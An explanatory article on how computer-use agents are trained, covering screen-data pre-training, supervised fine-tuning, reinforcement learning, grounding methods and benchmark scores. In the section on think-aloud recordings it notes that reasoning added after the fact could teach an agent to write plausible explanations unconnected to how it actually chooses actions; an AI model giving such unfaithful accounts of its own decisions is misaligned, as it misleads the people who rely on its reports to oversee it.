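# How computer-use agents are trained: pre-training on screen data, grounding and navigation fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning

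## Computer-use agents and the stages of their training

A computer-use agent is an AI model that completes tasks on a computer or phone by observing the screen and issuing mouse, keyboard or touch actions. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to export a spreadsheet as a PDF and attach it to an email, and the agent works through the windows and menus itself. The agent is built on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. The main attraction of these agents is that they can operate software that other programs can't control. Plenty of software, from old office systems to professional design tools, has no interface for other programs, but nearly all of it has a screen that an agent can use.

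Developers build a computer-use agent by further training an existing vision-language model, usually in stages. They train it first on a large, broad set of screen data, then on selected examples of tasks done well, and finally by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Some developers now skip the first stage because the models they start from have already learned a lot about screens.

### The loop of screenshot, thought and action

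The agent receives a screenshot, writes a short piece of reasoning (the "thought") and outputs an action. Ordinary software around the model carries out the action and takes a new screenshot. This cycle repeats until the agent declares the task finished or reaches the step limit. One round of observing, reasoning and acting is called a step, and the sequence of steps in one attempt is called a trajectory.

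Seen mathematically, the agent is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output:

P(thought, action | instruction, history, screenshot)

The vertical bar means "given". A language model generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the thought and the action. Every stage of training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities.

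Designs differ mostly in what they put under "history". Screenshots take up far more of a model's limited input than text does, so developers ration them. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, an early agent of this kind from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keep every past thought and action but only the most recent screenshots. With t for thoughts, a for actions and o for observations (the screenshots), their policy at step n is

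P(tₙ, aₙ | instruction, t₁, a₁, …, tₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, oₙ₋ₖ, …, oₙ)

where k is 5 in their experiments. Alibaba's Qwen Team and the academic XLang Lab, in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), allow 20 screenshots and replace older ones, ten at a time, with a fixed line of text. ByteDance's successor model, which the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes, also carries compressed summaries of what happened earlier. The choice has practical consequences: once a screenshot drops out, a price that appeared on it is available to the policy only if the agent wrote it into a thought, an action or a summary.

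The actions come from a fixed list, the action space. The one in UI-TARS is typical.

| Where it applies | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All devices | Click(x, y) | Clicks or taps at a point |
| | Drag(x1, y1, x2, y2) | Drags from one point to another |
| | Scroll(x, y, direction) | Scrolls at a point |
| | Type(content) | Types text |
| | Wait() | Pauses briefly |
| | Finished() | Marks the task as complete |
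| | CallUser() | Asks the user to step in, for example to log in |
| Desktop | Hotkey(key), LeftDouble(x, y), RightSingle(x, y) | Keyboard shortcut, double click, right click |
| Mobile | LongPress(x, y), PressBack(), PressHome(), PressEnter() | Long press and the phone's system keys |

Clicks, drags, scrolls and long presses need coordinates. Grounding is the skill of producing the right coordinates from a description such as "the Submit button". UI-TARS-2 can also run terminal commands and call external tools, whereas Qwen-CUA in its standard form can use only the mouse and keyboard. *UI-Mate* (Tencent, 2026) lets the model issue several actions in one response, with no new screenshot until all of them have run. It measures task length in responses, so a "step" may include more actions in one paper than in another.

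Suppose an agent is told to rename draft.txt to report.txt, and a file window is already open. The coordinates below run from 0 to 1000 across and down the screen, as in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) from the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng.

1. The screenshot shows the file's icon. The thought notes that the rename command should be in the file's menu, and the action is RightSingle(212, 340).
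2. The new screenshot shows an open menu with "Rename" in it. The action is Click(268, 522).
3. A text box has opened over the file's name, with the old name selected. The action is Type, with "report.txt" and a line break as its content.
4. The window now lists report.txt and no draft.txt. The action is Finished().

The agent could not have scripted these actions in advance, because the position of "Rename" was unknown until the menu opened. If the folder already held a report.txt, the last screenshot would show a warning, and the right fourth action might be CallUser(). Finished() records only the agent's own judgment. Tencent's *UI-Mate* notes that the trajectory alone cannot establish success, so in training and testing a separate program inspects the machine afterwards. Here it would list the folder and compare the names.

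Early systems split this work among components. A planner, usually a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, decided what to do next, a detector found the named element on the screen, and an executor turned the result into a click. The split made sense while general models were poor at locating interface elements. On ScreenSpot, which tests this skill, Qin and colleagues list GPT-4o at 18.3% alone and 81.4% when paired with a specialised locating model. But developers had to write instructions for carrying out tasks into prompts and scripts by hand and revise them whenever an interface changed, and experience from running the system was rarely used to improve the model. The phone maker vivo's AI Lab adds, in its *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), that errors spread from module to module as tasks grew longer and that repeated calls made agents slow. A single model trained end to end, from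 pixels to action, removes the hand-offs between components. One such model, the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS, scored 89.5% on ScreenSpot without a separate locating model. However, a detector can learn from isolated labelled screenshots, while a single model needs recordings that join perception, reasoning and action, and few of these existed.

### What each stage supplies

Pre-training is the first and largest phase of training such a model, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and images. Continual pre-training extends this to a large, broad set of screen data, such as screenshots with descriptions of their elements, software tutorials and recorded actions, which developers partly collect and partly synthesise. This stage is meant to make the model generally familiar with screens, so that it can read small text, know what a gear icon usually does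 and see what changed after a click. The amount of data matters more at this stage than its polish. For example, vivo adds single screenshot-and-action pairs to its pre-training data after rule-based cleaning, even when the attempt they came from later fails, because the individual steps may still be correct.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce chosen example outputs, token by token. Training minimises the sum of −log P(thought, action | instruction, history, screenshot) over the steps of the examples, which raises the probability of what the demonstrator did. The screenshots and the instruction serve only as context. SFT is meant to teach navigation, the ability to choose a sequence of actions that takes a task from its first screen to its goal. Developers select examples for quality at this stage. NorthCUA's first stage used more than 100,000 trajectories, averaging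 roughly 40 interface actions each, while its SFT stage used only about 3,000, averaging around 100. A familiar weakness of imitation is that when an agent working alone makes a mistake no demonstrator made, it reaches a screen that the demonstrations don't cover.

Reinforcement learning (RL) addresses this by having the model attempt tasks itself. Each attempt, or rollout, receives a reward, and training raises the probability of the outputs in attempts that scored better than expected and lowers it for those that scored worse. The aim is to maximise E[R(τ)], the average reward R over the trajectories τ that the policy produces. In *UI-Mate*, for example, R is 1 if the checking program finds the task done and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to demonstrate the correct actions, so the agent can learn from its own mistakes and find routes that no annotator took. RL is meant to make the agent reliable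 over whole tasks. It needs a lot of computing capacity because every rollout occupies a working computer, and the Qwen team had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors for it. It also needs a policy that sometimes succeeds. If every attempt at a task fails, comparing the attempts doesn't show which actions to reinforce, which is one reason why SFT comes first.

The first two stages differ less than their names suggest. Both usually train the model to predict recorded outputs, but on different selections of data. Qin and colleagues ran continual pre-training on nearly all their data at a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), then an "annealing" phase on high-quality subsets, which produced the model they named UI-TARS-SFT. Their third phase used direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than RL in a live environment. Annotators marked wrong actions in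 the agent's own trajectories and supplied corrections, and training raised the probability of each correction relative to the error it replaced. NorthCUA's developers call their first stage "mid-training", although much of its data consists of complete, successful trajectories that another team might have classed as SFT data.

| System | Date | Starting model or size | Stages in order | Scale and setting |
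|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, Qin and colleagues | January 2025 | Qwen2-VL | Continual pre-training, annealing, preference training (DPO) | About 50 billion tokens in all |
| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | September 2025 | Seed1.6 | Continual pre-training, SFT, RL, in repeated cycles | Several thousand virtual machines |
| *Qwen-CUA* | August 2026 | Qwen, 397 billion parameters | SFT and RL, in repeated rounds | About 40,000 tasks with automatic checks |
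| *UI-Mate* | August 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | SFT, RL | RL in many parallel environments |
| *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* | September 2026 | 35 billion parameters | Continual pre-training, SFT, RL | RL on hundreds of real phones |
| *NorthCUA Technical Report* | November 2026 | Qwen3.5, three sizes | Mid-training, SFT, RL | Over 4 million actions, then about 310,000, then about 2,000 RL tasks |

Qwen-CUA and UI-Mate start with SFT and RL and report no separate pre-training stage. The most likely explanation is that general models now already have the knowledge that UI-TARS had to add. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a hard version of the locating test, UI-TARS reports a score of 1.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B, the starting point of its smaller main model, and 35.7% for the finished 7-billion-parameter agent. NorthCUA reports 68.4% for the general-purpose Qwen3.5-27B without further training by an agent developer.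 The pattern is similar for whole tasks. On Tencent's benchmark of 100 long office tasks, UI-Mate completes 41.0%, which is 17.7 points more than its base model, so the base model completed about 23% before Tencent trained it.

This does not make the first stage obsolete. The NorthCUA team started from Qwen3.5, kept the stage, and used direct grounding examples only there. Their 35-billion-parameter agent scores 92.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, against 64.5% for the released Qwen3.5 model of the same size. The comparison is imprecise, because different teams ran the two tests and the agent also went through SFT, but a 28-point gap leaves a wide margin for error. A team with a strong base model can skip the stage if it can gather enough good trajectories, though it might still benefit from more screen data.

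### What the benchmarks measure, and current scores

The ScreenSpot benchmarks test grounding alone. The model is given one screenshot and one instruction and outputs a point, which is correct if it falls inside the box around the target. The original ScreenSpot covers mobile, desktop and web screens, and ScreenSpot v2 corrects errors in its labels. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 examples from high-resolution screens of 23 professional applications, where a target may be only a few pixels wide. UI-TARS had the top score on ScreenSpot-Pro in January 2025, with 38.1%. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* gives 93.3% for the team's largest model. In the same team's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 80.0%.

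AndroidWorld tests agents on whole tasks in an emulated Android phone, and a task counts as completed if the phone ends in the required state. Developers' self-reported scores have risen from 46.6% for UI-TARS to 73.3% for UI-TARS-2 and 84.9% for BlueLM-GUI.

OSWorld, from the University of Hong Kong, does the same for desktop computers. It has 369 tasks on virtual machines with real applications, and a program checks the resulting files or settings. According to Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop*, an Italian trade article, a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified appeared in July 2025 and fixed more than 300 problems in the instructions and checkers. Some teams run only 361 tasks, leaving out eight that need a Google Drive account.

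| Model | OSWorld-Verified (%) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 87.6 | Its own developers |
| Qwen-CUA | 86.2 | Its own developers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4 | Comparisons by Qwen's developers and by Google |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | Comparisons by Qwen's developers and by Google |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4 | Its own developer, Google |
| UI-Mate-27B | 77.0 | Its own developers |
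| GPT-5.4 | 75.0 | Press report |
| Human baseline | 72.4 | Press report |

Google's figures come from The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. The article calls the benchmark OSWorld, but its numbers for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 match those that Qwen's developers report for OSWorld-Verified. XLang Lab co-developed Qwen-CUA and also created OSWorld. Independent runs of the two top-scoring systems would be stronger evidence, though this overlap is not evidence of anything improper. The table is also not a final ranking, since NorthCUA's developers report that their largest model beats two newer systems, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, on the same benchmark.

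*cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast these agents work, notes that several developers now claim scores above the human baseline. But Digitalic relays criticisms of the OSWorld tasks from the research institute Epoch AI: many take fewer than ten steps, an agent can solve about 15% of them from the terminal without touching the graphical interface, and a further 30% allow shortcuts through Python scripts. About a tenth depend on changing live web data. Scores also depend on how many steps an agent is allowed. In January 2025, on the original OSWorld, Anthropic's Claude scored 14.9% with 15 steps and 22.0% with 50, while UI-TARS rose only from 22.7% to 24.6%. A ranking at one step limit may therefore not hold at another, and NorthCUA's developers now allow 100 steps.

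OSWorld 2.0 addresses some of these complaints with 108 longer workflows in which later work depends on earlier results. The NorthCUA evaluation allows the agent up to 500 steps on each. The benchmark produces two scores that are not interchangeable. Binary completion counts a task only if the agent met every requirement, while partial completion averages the share of credit earned on each task. Qwen-CUA-Max's developers report that it reaches 21.2% binary and 53.3% partial completion, compared with 18.5% and 48.4% for the smaller Qwen-CUA and 2.5% and 22.5% for the general model Qwen3.7. If finished tasks count as full marks in the partial score, the tasks that Qwen-CUA-Max left unfinished earned about 41% of their credit on average. A task can earn this partial credit even if the user doesn't get the result they wanted, such as a sent invoice. On OSWorld-Verified, the same model scores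 87.6%.

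## Pre-training on synthetic and collected screen data

The web is full of photographs with captions, but it has few screenshots with descriptions and even fewer step-by-step recordings of people using software. Developers therefore have to produce most of the data for continual pre-training. Synthetic data comes from programs and models that render a screen and write the text about it. Harvested data comes from tutorials and videos that people published to teach each other, which developers collect and convert. Human-recorded data comes from people recruited to work while a tool logs what they do.

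### From a rendered page to training examples

Synthetic data is easy to produce because software already holds a machine-readable list of what it draws. Qin and colleagues combined automatic crawling with human exploration to also reach pages that appear only after several clicks. As each page rendered, parsing tools saved a screenshot and recorded every element's type, text, bounding box (the rectangle it occupies) and depth in the page's hierarchy.

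Imagine a display settings page with a "Dark mode" switch, a brightness slider and a "Reset" button. The record for the switch might be:

type: switch; text: "Dark mode"; box: (820, 140) to (880, 170); depth: 5

The record doesn't include what the switch looks like or what it is for. A vision-language model describes both, and the results become examples for five training tasks.

| Task | Input | Text the agent learns to produce |
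|---|---|---|
| Element description | The screenshot | "Switch. Grey track with a white knob on the left. To the right of the label 'Dark mode', above the slider. Turns the dark colour scheme on or off." The same follows for every other element. |
| Dense captioning | The screenshot | "A display settings page with three rows. The top row has a 'Dark mode' switch, which is off. Below it is a brightness slider at about two thirds, and at the bottom right a 'Reset' button." |
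| State-transition captioning | Two screenshots in a row | "The knob has moved to the right and the background has turned dark. Someone probably clicked the 'Dark mode' switch." |
| Question answering | The screenshot and "How can I dim the screen without changing its colours?" | "Move the brightness slider to the left." |
| Numbered marks | The screenshot with 1, 2 and 3 drawn on the controls, and "What does 3 do?" | "It is the 'Reset' button, which restores the default display settings." |

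Element description teaches the agent to connect a control's appearance with its function. It is mainly for small controls such as icons, which may measure only 10 by 10 pixels on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. Dense captioning teaches layout. A model writes the target caption by merging the descriptions of all the elements and adding captions for any pictures on the page.

State-transition captioning teaches the agent to recognise what an action changed, which it has to do after every click. Some of the screenshot pairs show changes that no user caused, such as an animation or a background update, so the agent also learns that a change may not come from its last action. Question answering requires it to combine facts about several elements. Set-of-mark prompting uses numbered marks to teach it to connect a visible label with the element underneath. The team varied the marks' shape, colour and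 size.

The same boxes supply coordinate targets for grounding. The open datasets that Qin and colleagues added contain about 14.8 million labelled elements from the web, 2.5 million from phones and 1.1 million from desktop software.

After training, their 7-billion-parameter agent scored 79.7 on VisualWebBench, a test of web page understanding, compared with 73.3 for its base model. On WebSRC, which asks questions about web pages, the score rose from 81.8 to 93.6. The agent had trained on all the team's data, so these gains can't be credited to the five tasks alone.

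### Tutorials and videos

A parsed page shows where the controls are but contains little about how people get work done with them. Tutorials fill part of this gap. Qin and colleagues started with MINT and OmniCorpus, two public collections of web documents that mix text and images. Few of the documents are software tutorials, so the team filtered them in stages:

1. They picked out good tutorials by hand and trained fastText, a small text classifier, to distinguish these from random documents. The classifier made the first cut.
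2. A language model removed documents that had passed by mistake. The team repeated both steps over several rounds to find more of the real tutorials.
3. They deleted duplicates, using web addresses and a hashing method that detects near-identical texts.
4. A language model rewrote the text of every tutorial and dropped irrelevant material.

About 6 million tutorials remained, with 510 text tokens and 3.3 images each on average. That is roughly 3 billion text tokens.

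Tutorials often skip steps and rarely give the exact position of a click. A screen recording shows the steps and the click positions, but it comes without a log of the mouse and keyboard, so developers must infer the actions from the picture. *Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this on a very large scale. The team started with the titles, descriptions and keywords of 500 million YouTube videos, because storing the videos themselves would have taken hundreds of petabytes. A text classifier cut the list to about 20 million. Another model then examined the first minute of each video and scored it from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity of instruction and recording quality. The team kept the 4.16 million videos that scored at least 4.2 on all three, which made up less than 1% of the original list and contained about 300,000 hours of content.

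Google's Gemini 3 Pro annotated these videos in segments of up to four minutes, with its results for earlier segments as context. It recorded the task and the time, type and reason for each action. Long videos have to be compressed to fit into the model, which makes the images too coarse to locate a click. For each action, the pipeline therefore took three sharp frames from the original video, at the annotated time and half a second before and after it. Gemini looked for the target in each frame, and the pipeline used the first frame in which Gemini found it. If Gemini found it in none of them, the pipeline dropped the action.

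The resulting dataset, WildGUI, has 12.7 million trajectories and 124.5 million screenshots from more than 1,500 applications and websites. Xiong and colleagues put the cost at about 7.6 cents per sample, or almost $1 million in total if each trajectory counts as one sample. Because people performed the actions, WildGUI is as realistic as harvested data. But a model wrote all the labels, so they can be wrong in the same ways as those of synthetic data.

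The team trained on WildGUI for about 200 billion tokens, four times the total for UI-TARS, with three tasks:

- locating an element from a description of it
- predicting the next action from one screenshot and the user's task
- predicting the actions over a whole sequence of screenshots

### Recorded users who think aloud

The open datasets that Qin and colleagues gathered included about 145,000 multi-step recordings from phones and 6,400 from the web, but none from desktop software, so the team had annotators record desktop tasks. For the successor model, ByteDance also found too little public data on Chinese-language applications, so it installed a tool on annotators' own computers that recorded in the background during normal use.

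A log of clicks doesn't include the reasons for them. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes a pilot study in which the team added reasoning to actions that had already been recorded. The attempt failed because it was nearly impossible to reconstruct what the annotator had been thinking. Suppose a log shows someone opening the display settings and clicking "Reset". They may have moved the slider and seen no effect, or they may have changed a setting by accident and been unable to find it again. A reason added later could fit the click and still be wrong. An agent trained on many such reasons could learn to write plausible explanations that have little to do with how it chooses its actions.

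ByteDance describes the pilot only briefly and gives no scores, so we can't tell how much harm the added reasoning did. Such reasoning may still be useful, since Gemini's reasons in WildGUI were also written after the fact, and training on that dataset improved agents overall.

ByteDance then asked annotators to speak their thoughts aloud as they worked, and software matched the audio to their actions. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices tackled unfamiliar ones by trial and error and could search the web for help, so the data also showed people learning to use a new interface. After speech recognition transcribed the audio, a language model turned the transcript into coherent text, and the team used programs to vary the wording and enrich the reasoning. The final text is therefore partly a model's work, even though people recorded the original data. This editing makes the text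 easier to learn from, but it might also remove some of the hesitation and false starts that made the novices worth recording.

### The loss, the frozen parts and the general data

As in supervised fine-tuning, the objective is the next-token loss. For an input x, such as a screenshot and a question, and a target text y, it is

L(θ) = −E[ Σⱼ log π_θ(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, π_θ for the probabilities it assigns, and E for the average over the training data. The loss counts only the tokens of y, which are the answer in the example with numbered marks. If the model gives "Reset" a probability of 0.5 and then "button" a probability of 0.8, these two tokens add −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 ≈ 0.92 to the loss. Xiong and colleagues compute the loss for their long sequences on text tokens alone, so their model isn't trained to predict screenshots.

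In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, and a projector converts these into a form the language model can use. Developers can train all three parts or freeze some, leaving their weights unchanged. According to the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, vivo updated only the language model during pre-training on 15 billion tokens, about 70% of them from trajectories. The company wanted to teach the model how decisions follow from one another over a task while preserving its ability to read a screen. Xiong and colleagues trained the vision encoder as well, but at a lower learning rate than the language model.

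Fine-tuning results give some evidence on which parts of a model to train. In *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents*, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model that was already good at grounding. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Average accuracy on ScreenSpot was 75.3% when the matrices were added only to the vision side, 79.8% when they were added only to the language model and 80.1% when they were added to both. For a base model that already reads screens well, training the language model seems to give most of the benefit. A model that has seen few screens might need more training of its vision encoder.

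Freezing the encoder doesn't protect every visual skill. vivo's agent kept the same encoder through pre-training and fine-tuning, but it scored 91.9% on ScreenSpot v2, compared with 94.3% for its base model. Developers mix in other data to limit this loss of old skills during new training, known as catastrophic forgetting. vivo includes screen-understanding data to preserve grounding, and general questions and reasoning problems because an agent needs those skills to break down goals and handle errors. It also adds examples of tool use, which resemble screen tasks. ByteDance relies far more heavily on general data, and agent data makes up only a small fraction of the pre-training mix for UI-TARS-2.

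### How labelling errors reach the agent

The next-token loss measures how well the model predicts the target text, whether or not the text is true, so the model also learns errors in the labels. In synthetic data, a single wrong box can spoil several examples. For example, a banner might push the settings page down by 40 pixels after the parser has read the boxes but before it saves the screenshot. The box for "Dark mode" now covers the space above the switch. The model that writes descriptions may describe the wrong thing, and the dense caption will include the error. The numbered mark lands in the wrong place, and the coordinate target trains the agent to click 40 pixels too high. Qin and colleagues build captions up from single elements because small parts are easier to describe accurately, but with this method an error in one box also affects everything built from it.

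Descriptions written by a model can also be wrong when the box is right. The model might see a circular arrow on the "Reset" button and write that the button reloads the page. Such mistakes do limited damage if they are occasional and random. For example, if 19 out of 20 descriptions of the arrow are correct, the loss is lowest when the agent gives the correct meaning a probability of about 95%. But if the same model writes all the descriptions and always misreads that icon, nothing in the data corrects the mistake, and the agent learns it.

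Errors accumulate over a trajectory, so many trajectories can contain mistakes even when most individual actions are correct. Xiong and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen actions in WildGUI by hand and found that more than 95% had correct details. The trajectories average 9.7 steps. If accuracy were exactly 95% and errors were independent, only about 61% of trajectories of that length would be error-free (0.95^9.7 ≈ 0.61). Errors probably cluster in difficult videos, which would make that share higher.

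### Volume against filtering

Xiong and colleagues make the strongest case for large amounts of pre-training data. They trained Xiaomi's Mimo-VL-7B with and without the 200 billion tokens of pre-training, and with and without fine-tuning on about 15 billion tokens of cleaner public data. The CAGUI benchmark in the table tests single actions in Chinese-language phone apps.

| Training added to Mimo-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | CAGUI (%) | AndroidWorld (%) |
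|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 63.4 | 16.4 |
| Pre-training only | 28.2 | 45.7 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 49.3 | 64.2 | 23.3 |
| Both | 56.9 | 71.0 | 31.9 |

The headline gain of 15.7 points on ScreenSpot-Pro is the finished agent's improvement over the untouched base model. Compared with fine-tuning alone, adding pre-training raised the score by 7.6 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 8.6 on AndroidWorld, or about 10 more of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. On OSWorld, the gain was 1.9 points, from 10.4% to 12.3%. Pre-training without fine-tuning lowered all three scores in the table, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to the model's need for better-quality examples before it can follow complex instructions.

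They also report that accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro kept rising up to 200 billion tokens, with no clear sign of levelling off. But their curve probably overstates the value of the extra tokens, because part of the rise seems to come from fine-tuning. The curve starts at about 41%, the base model's score without fine-tuning, and ends at 56.9%, the score with fine-tuning.

Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit argue that developers need far less synthetic data if they choose it well. They reduced 4.8 million synthetic grounding examples to 12,000, or 0.25%. First they ran the base model on the examples and set aside those it already got right. Some of the remaining examples only looked hard because their boxes were wrong. To find these, they trained a second copy of the model to judge whether an instruction matched a box. They used the easy examples as correct pairs and swapped boxes within a screenshot to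 make incorrect ones. They then grouped similar examples and kept the most typical of each group, which removed repetitive instructions such as "Click on Cell F42". Finally, they used GPT-4o mini to screen out ambiguous cases and checked the final set by hand.

With the same training settings, the filtered set gave better results than the original data in every configuration tested. This is good evidence that most of the original examples were unnecessary for that model. It doesn't show which filter mattered, because the filtered set was harder, cleaner and more varied. The matching model and the trained model also came from the same base model, so they may share weaknesses.

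The result applies to a narrower problem than pre-training, because Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit started with a model that had already been trained on a lot of data and could locate most elements. After supervised fine-tuning on the 12,000 examples, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 80.1% on ScreenSpot. UGround, a grounding model trained on much more synthetic data, scored 77.7% with 2 billion parameters and 86.3% with 7 billion. On AndroidControl, a test of individual phone actions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.2% when given only the overall goal, compared with 50.0% for the smaller UGround, although UGround had been trained for that test.

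In *Ferret-UI Lite*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) favour large, varied training data for small models. They trained Apple's 3-billion-parameter agent with supervised fine-tuning on a broad mixture of public and synthetic data, followed by reinforcement learning. One of their methods joins several labelled screenshots into a single large image, which makes the targets harder to find. It needs no new labels from a model, so it adds no new labelling errors. The method improved grounding, especially on ScreenSpot-Pro. A balanced mix of grounding and navigation data also worked better than a mix dominated by either. The agent reached 53.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 28.0% on AndroidWorld and 19.8% on OSWorld. Its small size may explain part of that gap, but good grounding was clearly not enough for whole tasks.

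The content of the data may matter more than the amount. When Xiong and colleagues left out the task of predicting actions over whole sequences, the AndroidWorld score fell from 31.9% to 24.1%, almost back to the 23.3% without any pre-training, while the ScreenSpot-Pro score fell only 2.3 points. vivo's experiments also suggest that content matters more. On the lab's own test of phone tasks, its base model completed 36.6%, fine-tuning raised this to 64.1%, and adding pre-training raised it to 70.8%. When vivo cut the screen-understanding data, making the pre-training set about 40% smaller, and quadrupled the share of trajectories, the success rate was 71.9%. The lab also doubled the share of trajectories in fine-tuning, which may explain the small improvement, but the agent evidently did not need the screen data that vivo removed. For a developer with a recent base model, adding more recordings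 of whole tasks would probably help more than adding more descriptions of single screens.

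## Grounding: turning an instruction into a point on the screen

Developers train grounding on screenshots paired with instructions and the correct positions.

### From "click Submit" to a mouse event

Suppose the screen measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and the agent has decided to click "Submit". The button fills the rectangle from (1600, 40) to (1680, 72), measured from the top left corner, so its centre is at (1640, 56). It covers about 0.12% of the screen, which is normal for desktop software. Annotators for *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) labelled 3.56 million elements, and the average one covered 0.13% of its screenshot. The click then takes four steps.

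1. Software shrinks the screenshot if it exceeds the model's pixel limit. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MHVF*, write the scale as s = min(1, √(P / (W × H))), where W and H are the screenshot's width and height and P is the limit. If P is 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, s is 1 and the image stays as it is.
2. The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns them into tokens. If each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, the screen becomes roughly 2,600 tokens, and the button touches six of them.
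3. The model writes the position as text, for example Click(854, 52) on a scale from 0 to 1000.
4. Software converts these numbers back into pixels, moves the pointer there, and sends a press and a release of the mouse button.

The conversion works like this:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Centre in pixels | 1640 | 56 |
| On the 0–1000 scale | 1640 / 1920 × 1000 = 854.17 | 56 / 1080 × 1000 = 51.85 |
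| Rounded, as the model writes it | 854 | 52 |
| Back in pixels | 854 × 1920 / 1000 = 1639.68 | 52 × 1080 / 1000 = 56.16 |
| Error in pixels | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The rounding error is at most half a unit of the scale, or 0.96 pixels across and 0.54 pixels down on this screen. Even a 10-pixel icon has 5 pixels on each side of its centre, so rounding alone won't cause a miss. Confusing one scale with another causes much larger errors. Chen and colleagues' model uses coordinates from 0 to 1, while other models output pixel positions. If the software read (854, 52) as pixels, the click would land 786 pixels left of the button's centre, and the model would appear to be bad at grounding.

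The first step reduces accuracy more for small targets. On a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, the same limit gives s = 0.5, so a 10-pixel icon shrinks to 5 pixels and fills about 3% of one token's area. Two toolbar icons that differ by a small mark may look the same, and better training of the output can't recover the lost detail. Scaling the predicted point back to the real screen also doubles any error, so a miss of 3 pixels from the icon's center becomes a miss of 6, which is outside the icon. Raising the limit avoids these problems, but the full image has four times as many tokens to process.

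### Why the token loss fits geometry badly

In supervised grounding, the target text is the pair of numbers, and training minimises −log P of its tokens. This loss doesn't depend on how far a wrong number is from the right one. Suppose the correct number is 854 and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3, whether the other 90% went to 855, which is two pixels away, or to 154, on the other side of the screen. If the model writes one digit at a time, a low probability for the correct first digit adds the same loss as an equally low probability for the correct last digit, although an error in the first digit moves the click by at least 192 pixels and an error in the last can move it by as little as 2. Adjacent numbers can also differ in every digit, as 799 and 800 do.

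The loss also counts only one answer as correct. Any point with a horizontal value from 834 to 874 and a vertical value from 38 to 66 is inside the "Submit" button, so 1,189 answers would work. Training raises the probability of (854, 52) and lowers that of the other 1,188.

If the loss did measure distance, as squared error does, a model that couldn't tell which of two identical buttons the user meant would minimize its expected error by predicting the point halfway between them, where there might be nothing to click. A model that writes coordinates as tokens can divide its probability between the two buttons and then choose one.

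In practice the mismatch seems tolerable. Feizi and colleagues trained their GroundNext models on text coordinates, then added reinforcement learning with a reward based on distance from the target's edge. The average score over five benchmarks rose by 2.0 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter one. The reinforcement learning used only 10,000 examples, so a longer run might have raised scores more.

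### Boxes, patch scores and zooming

A model can write a box instead of a point, here (833, 37, 875, 67), and the software clicks the centre. Chen and colleagues use boxes because the size of the box helps in deciding how far to zoom in. The loss is the same as for a point, but the model has to produce four numbers instead of two. The centre can also be the wrong place to click, as when a link wraps over two lines and leaves a gap in the middle of its box.

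Coordinate-free methods drop the numbers and score the patches. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) describes how GUI-Actor, the best known of them, does this. The model outputs a special marker token, and an added component compares the marker's internal state with that of every patch. If patch i gets the score sᵢ, its weight is

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Training raises the weights of all the patches the target touches, such as the six for the "Submit" button, so the model doesn't have to memorise a single correct point. It also doesn't have to learn which coordinates go with which place in the image. One pass can yield several candidate regions, and a second model can choose among them.

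This approach needs an extra component for clicks, alongside the text output that the agent still uses for typing and shortcuts. Patches are also coarse, so a 10-pixel icon may share one with its neighbours. *Seg2Click* (2026) therefore scores individual pixels. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as its base model, it reaches 47.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 4.8 points more than GUI-Actor with the same base. However, GroundNext-3B, which also starts from that model but writes coordinates as text, scores 48.6% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The training data differ, so these scores don't show which format is better, but text coordinates are evidently not much of a handicap.

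A smaller change still has the model write coordinates as text but makes the right numbers easier to find. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* adds "ruler tokens", which mark known positions like the grid lines on a map, so the model can adjust a nearby value instead of generating one from scratch. Accuracy rose on all three ScreenSpot benchmarks, with the largest gains on high-resolution screens.

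Zooming deals with the lost pixels directly. The model gives a first answer on the whole screenshot, software cuts out the area around it from the original image, and the model answers again on the enlarged crop. If the crop's top left corner is at (x₀, y₀), its size is w by h, and the second answer is (u, v) on a scale from 0 to 1, then the click goes to

(x₀ + u × w, y₀ + v × h)

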